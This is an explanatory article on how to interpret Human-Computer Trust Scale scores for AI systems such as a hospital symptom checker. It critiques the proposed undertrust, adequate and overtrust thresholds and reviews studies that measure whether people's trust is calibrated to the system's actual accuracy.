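A hospital that settles on one wording and surveys its patients might get an average HCTS score of 3.4 out of 5 for its symptom checker. That number means little by itself. It is slightly above the midpoint of 3, but the midpoint marks a neutral answer and doesn't show how much trust the symptom checker deserves. The staff will want to know whether 3.4 is a high score and whether it means patients trust the symptom checker more than they should.

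The simplest way to interpret a trust score is to compare it with another score from the same study. If similar patients gave the previous version a lower score, such as 3.1, patients trust the new version more, whatever either number means on its own. But they could still trust both versions too much or too little.

Researchers can also compare a score with norms, the distribution of scores from many earlier studies. The HCTS has none yet. Beltrão and colleagues note that researchers have analysed their HCTS studies in isolation, and that scores from different studies are hard to compare because the setting and the material people see affect their answers. Their 2026 data can serve as a rough substitute for norms. Based on the published group averages and standard errors, people scored about 3.1 on average for police facial recognition and for biometric payment, with a standard deviation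 of about 0.7. A patient with a score of 3.4 would be above about two-thirds of them. This comparison is imperfect for a medical program because the data concern other technologies. It also suits individual patients better than the hospital's average, because averages vary much less than individual scores. Even good norms would show only how much people usually trust a system, which may be too much.

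A third approach is to attach words to the numbers. The System Usability Scale gives products a score from 0 to 100, but for more than a decade its users had little idea what a 70 meant. Aaron Bangor, Philip Kortum and James Miller then analysed surveys in which people rated a product on the scale and also chose one of seven adjectives, such as "poor", "good" or "excellent". They used the results to match scores to adjectives and to identify which scores are "not acceptable", "marginal" or "acceptable".

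Self-report questionnaires suit usability because easier is nearly always better, and because users are the best judges of whether they find a product easy to use. Patients are also the best judges of how much they trust a symptom checker, but they are not the best judges of how much they should trust it.

### From seven phrases to three verdicts

Beltrão and colleagues adapted the method for the HCTS. They pooled seven surveys about police facial recognition, with 711 respondents, and five about paying by facial recognition, with 227. Respondents watched a short video about the technology, answered the nine items, and then chose one of seven phrases to describe their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely".

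The researchers wanted to keep only groups whose HCTS scores clearly differed. In the facial recognition study, all seven groups had significantly different averages. In the smaller payment study, four pairs of neighbouring groups did not differ significantly, so the researchers kept merging neighbours and retesting until four groups remained that differed in both studies. The number of groups therefore depended partly on the payment study's sample size, which was only about 32 people per phrase.

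| Final label | Facial recognition: people, average score | Payment: people, average score | 95% confidence interval, both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| I completely do not trust it | 50, 1.98 | 21, 2.28 | 1.97 to 2.28 |
| I am not sure if I trust it | 187, 2.79 | 61, 2.81 | 2.74 to 2.86 |
| I trust it moderately | 281, 3.12 | 73, 3.11 | 3.06 to 3.17 |
| I trust it completely | 181, 3.68 | 62, 3.67 | 3.60 to 3.75 |

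The boundary between two neighbouring groups is halfway between the top of the lower group's interval and the bottom of the higher group's. For the two lowest groups, this gives (2.28 + 2.74) / 2, or 2.51. The other two boundaries are 2.96 and 3.38.

They argued that trust should usually be moderate to high, but not complete, so they classed the lowest label as undertrust, the highest as overtrust, and everything between as adequate. To allow for differences in context, they widened the adequate range beyond the halfway boundaries, so that it ran from the top of the lowest group's interval to the bottom of the highest group's, with some rounding.

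| HCTS score | Proposed interpretation |
|---|---|
| Up to 2.30 | Undertrust |
| 2.31 to 3.60 | Adequate |
| 3.61 or more | Overtrust |

The hospital's score of 3.4 counts as adequate. It would have counted as overtrust if the researchers had kept the halfway boundaries, because it is just above 3.38.

Beltrão and colleagues named "I trust it moderately" and "I mostly trust it" as desirable answers, but "I mostly trust it" is missing from the four final labels. The only groups that did not differ from each other were neighbouring ones, so the people who chose it must have been placed in either the "moderately" group or the "completely" group. The "completely" group seems more likely, because otherwise a quarter of respondents would have said that they completely trusted police facial recognition while giving it an average of only 3.68. If so, the threshold for overtrust is based partly on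 answers that the researchers considered desirable.

The bottom of the adequate range is also odd. People who were unsure whether they trusted the system averaged about 2.8, well inside the range, so a patient who doesn't know whether she trusts the symptom checker would be rated as having adequate trust. Beltrão and colleagues noticed that their values cluster around the midpoint, and they ask whether adequate trust is close to neutral or whether merging the groups produced this pattern.

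### Where individual people fall

The phrases account for roughly 40% of the variance in HCTS scores in the facial recognition study and 30% in the payment study, again calculated from the published averages and standard errors. That is respectable for a single question, but the groups' scores still overlap a lot.

A confidence interval around a group's average describes how precisely researchers know that average. It doesn't describe where the members of the group are. The interval for people who trusted the system completely is only 0.15 points wide, but their individual scores had a standard deviation of more than half a point. If scores within each group were roughly normally distributed, the proposed ranges would sort the facial recognition respondents about like this:

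| What people said | Undertrust | Adequate | Overtrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| I completely do not trust it | 70% | 30% | Under 1% |
| I am not sure if I trust it | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| I trust it moderately | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| I trust it completely | Under 1% | 45% | 55% |

Nearly half of the people who said they trusted the system completely would count as having adequate trust, not overtrust, because the threshold for overtrust is just below that group's average score.

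The thresholds also depend on how many people answered the survey. With four times as many respondents and the same averages, the confidence intervals would be half as wide, and the adequate range would grow to about 2.20 to 3.64. A patient whose nine answers add up to 20 has a score of 2.22, so she would move from undertrust to adequate with the same answers, only because the researchers had surveyed more people about police cameras. At the upper end of the range, one point on one item can change the category, since a total of 32 gives 3.56 (adequate) and 33 gives 3.67 (overtrust).

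If a hospital applied the ranges to its patients' average score instead of to individual scores, the result would almost always be adequate, since the average could pass 3.60 only if the typical patient answered much like people who say they trust a system completely. The average can also be adequate when no patient's score is. If half the patients score around 2.1 and the other half around 3.9, the average is 3.0, in the middle of the adequate range. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration for one user, one system and one scenario. It counts trust in a system as calibrated only if it is calibrated for all users and all scenarios, which no average can show.

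### The same score for a good system and a bad one

Better statistics could fix some of these problems, but not the most serious one, which is that a trust score doesn't account for how accurate the system is. Suppose patients give a score of 3.8 to two symptom checkers, one right in 99% of cases and the other in 60%. Under the proposed ranges, patients overtrust both. That is plausible for the second checker, but patients may well trust the first too little, for example if they often ignore its advice to go to hospital. No threshold on the trust scale can separate the two cases, because the scores are the same.

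In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed only studies that gave information about the system's ability. They left out studies that only tested whether an explanation raised trust, because nobody can judge whether such a rise is appropriate without knowing how good the system is. This ruled out various health studies, and only two of the 96 studies they included were from medicine. Beltrão and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of facial recognition or of the payment system.

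Accuracy alone wouldn't be enough to decide this either. A symptom checker that is right 60% of the time may be worth following if the patient's own guess is right only half the time. A patient with chest pain may still need to be cautious with a checker that is right 99% of the time, if the remaining 1% includes heart attacks.

Another problem with the HCTS is that perceived risk lowers its trust score, so programs that can do little harm will tend to look overtrusted. The surgeon who gave her scheduling program 4.22 and her tumour program 3.56 would be overtrusting the first and trusting the second adequately.

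Beltrão and colleagues write that the adequate range "is not normative" and should guide only a first interpretation, which researchers then complete by examining the separate constructs and the context. They treat the two extreme phrases as indications of undertrust and overtrust, not as evidence of how people behave. They also warn that the two technologies they studied are similar, and ask for research on whether the adequate range reflects appropriate trust.

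This reply is fair for a careful researcher, but "undertrust" and "overtrust" imply that the level of trust is wrong, even with the paper's caveat, which a busy product team will probably forget. A team that reads 3.8 as overtrust might add warnings to the checker that is right 99% of the time and frighten patients away from good advice. "Low", "middle" and "high" would fit the evidence better, as would a plain description, such as "these patients score like people who say they trust a system completely".

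### Changing the system to see whether trust follows

Measuring trust in one system once isn't enough to show that people judge the system well. A patient who trusts every program to be right 80% of the time will be perfectly calibrated for a program that is right 80% of the time, but only by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard from research on automation, where trust counts as appropriate if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, researchers have to make the system better or worse and measure how trust changes.

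The most common design in the review by Wischnewski and colleagues compares people who use a reliable system with people who use an unreliable one. If the first group reports more trust, the researchers conclude that trust is calibrated. Other studies vary reliability in several steps and calculate how closely trust follows it. Both designs can miss large errors. In this invented example, three patients estimate how often each of four versions of a symptom checker is right.

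| Actual accuracy | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| 70% | 70% | 85% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 90% |

All three trust better versions more, and for all three the correlation between estimate and accuracy is a perfect 1. But Patient 2 overestimates every version, by 12.5 points on average, and Patient 3 underestimates all but the best. A straight line fitted to each patient's answers shows the difference:

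estimate = a + b × accuracy

Patient 1 is perfectly calibrated, with a = 0 and b = 1. Patient 2 has b = 0.5, so her trust changes half as much as it should. Patient 3 has b = 2, so his trust changes twice as much as it should.

This calculation works because the estimates and the accuracy are both percentages, which a trust score from 1 to 5 is not. Researchers can rescale the score to 0 to 100, which turns 3.8 into 70, but a patient who mostly agrees with nine statements has not said that the checker is right 70% of the time.

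Some researchers avoid the problem of units by measuring behaviour. In an experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images participants should hand over at each level of the aid's reliability. For example, 18 might be too many and 10 too few. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, also measure the share of a task that people delegate, and combine it with survey answers. The survey answers help because someone who delegates too much may simply want less work.

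Across the 96 studies, people generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but in some studies they overtrusted the unreliable systems and undertrusted the reliable ones. People also reacted more strongly when a system got worse than when it improved. In one experiment, users judged a system that fell from perfect to 80% reliability to be less reliable than one that had been at 80% all along. A questionnaire given only at the end would have recorded different scores for two systems that were by then equally reliable.

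None of the 96 studies took place in the field, and most gave little information about the technology behind the automated system. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a 2019 experiment on AI systems in which trust grew with use if a system was right at least 70% of the time and fell if it was less accurate. Trust therefore changed in the right direction, but the result doesn't show whether people ended up trusting each system as much as its accuracy justified.

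For *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in Britain 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Each participant saw one of five sets of images, and the AI's accuracy varied between sets. After each image, participants used a slider to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. At the end, they filled in the 30-item Trust in AI Scale.

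The set of images accounted for 6.4% of the variance in people's trust in the separate predictions, but only 0.2% of the variance in their scores on the 30-item scale. Scores on the scale therefore hardly varied with the AI performance people had seen. One reason may be that many of the items measure other things, such as integrity and transparency. Another may be that participants didn't know the correct diagnoses. They had to judge the AI from its output and a short lesson on spotting melanoma, which would be hard without medical training.

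Ventura and colleagues also calculated the distance between each person's trust and the AI's measured performance. The set of images explained much more of the variance in this distance, about 12% for the questionnaire and 31% for the separate ratings. They took this as a sign that participants had noticed differences in quality, but it could arise even if nobody had. If everyone answers 70 whatever they see, people whose AI was right 60% of the time are 10 points too high, and those whose AI was right 80% of the time are 10 points too low. The set of images then predicts the signed distance perfectly, even though everyone's trust is the same. The figures for trust itself, 6.4% and 0.2%, are better evidence, but even they show only that trust differed between sets, not that it was higher where the AI was better.

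Calibration showed no sign of improving over the 15 images. This is weak evidence that people can't learn, since participants were never shown the correct answers and the statistical models meant to track calibration over time did not give reliable results. Telling people about the AI's weaknesses raised their trust, perhaps unexpectedly. Participants who learned that rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction gave average trust ratings of about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 among those who saw no examples. Whether the higher trust was an improvement depends on how accurate the AI was.

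Accuracy can also stay the same while the user's task changes. In the experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), the AI is right half the time in every condition, but its stated confidence follows one of four patterns. In one, it is right more often when its stated confidence is low. Participants try to predict from the confidence alone whether each answer is correct, and can beat chance only by learning the pattern. This tests whether people know when to trust a system, which a single score for the whole system can't measure.

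*CRiDiT* (2026) tries to monitor calibration during use. Its software estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness at each decision, and displays a warning if the gap is too large. The HCTS ranges leave out this comparison, but its accuracy depends on both estimates, and whoever sets the permitted gap still decides what counts as overtrust. The test had 15 participants, five for each scenario, which is too few to show whether the warnings were right.

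A hospital could run a simpler study with its own records. It would randomly assign patients to review 30 past cases in which the symptom checker had been right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and tell them the actual illness after each case. Patients would then estimate how many of the next 100 cases the checker would get right, and fill in the HCTS. The estimates would show directly whether patients expected too much or too little of the checker, and differences in HCTS scores between the groups would show whether the scale responds to accuracy and, if so, which of its constructs do.

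Only the competence items can obviously be checked against the checker's accuracy. For structural assurance, the hospital would have to ask a lawyer what protection patients really have. For benevolence, it could check whether the insurer's program sends fewer people to hospital than independent doctors would. A patient with a score of 3.4 might be right about the checker's accuracy, too optimistic about legal protection and too suspicious of the insurer.
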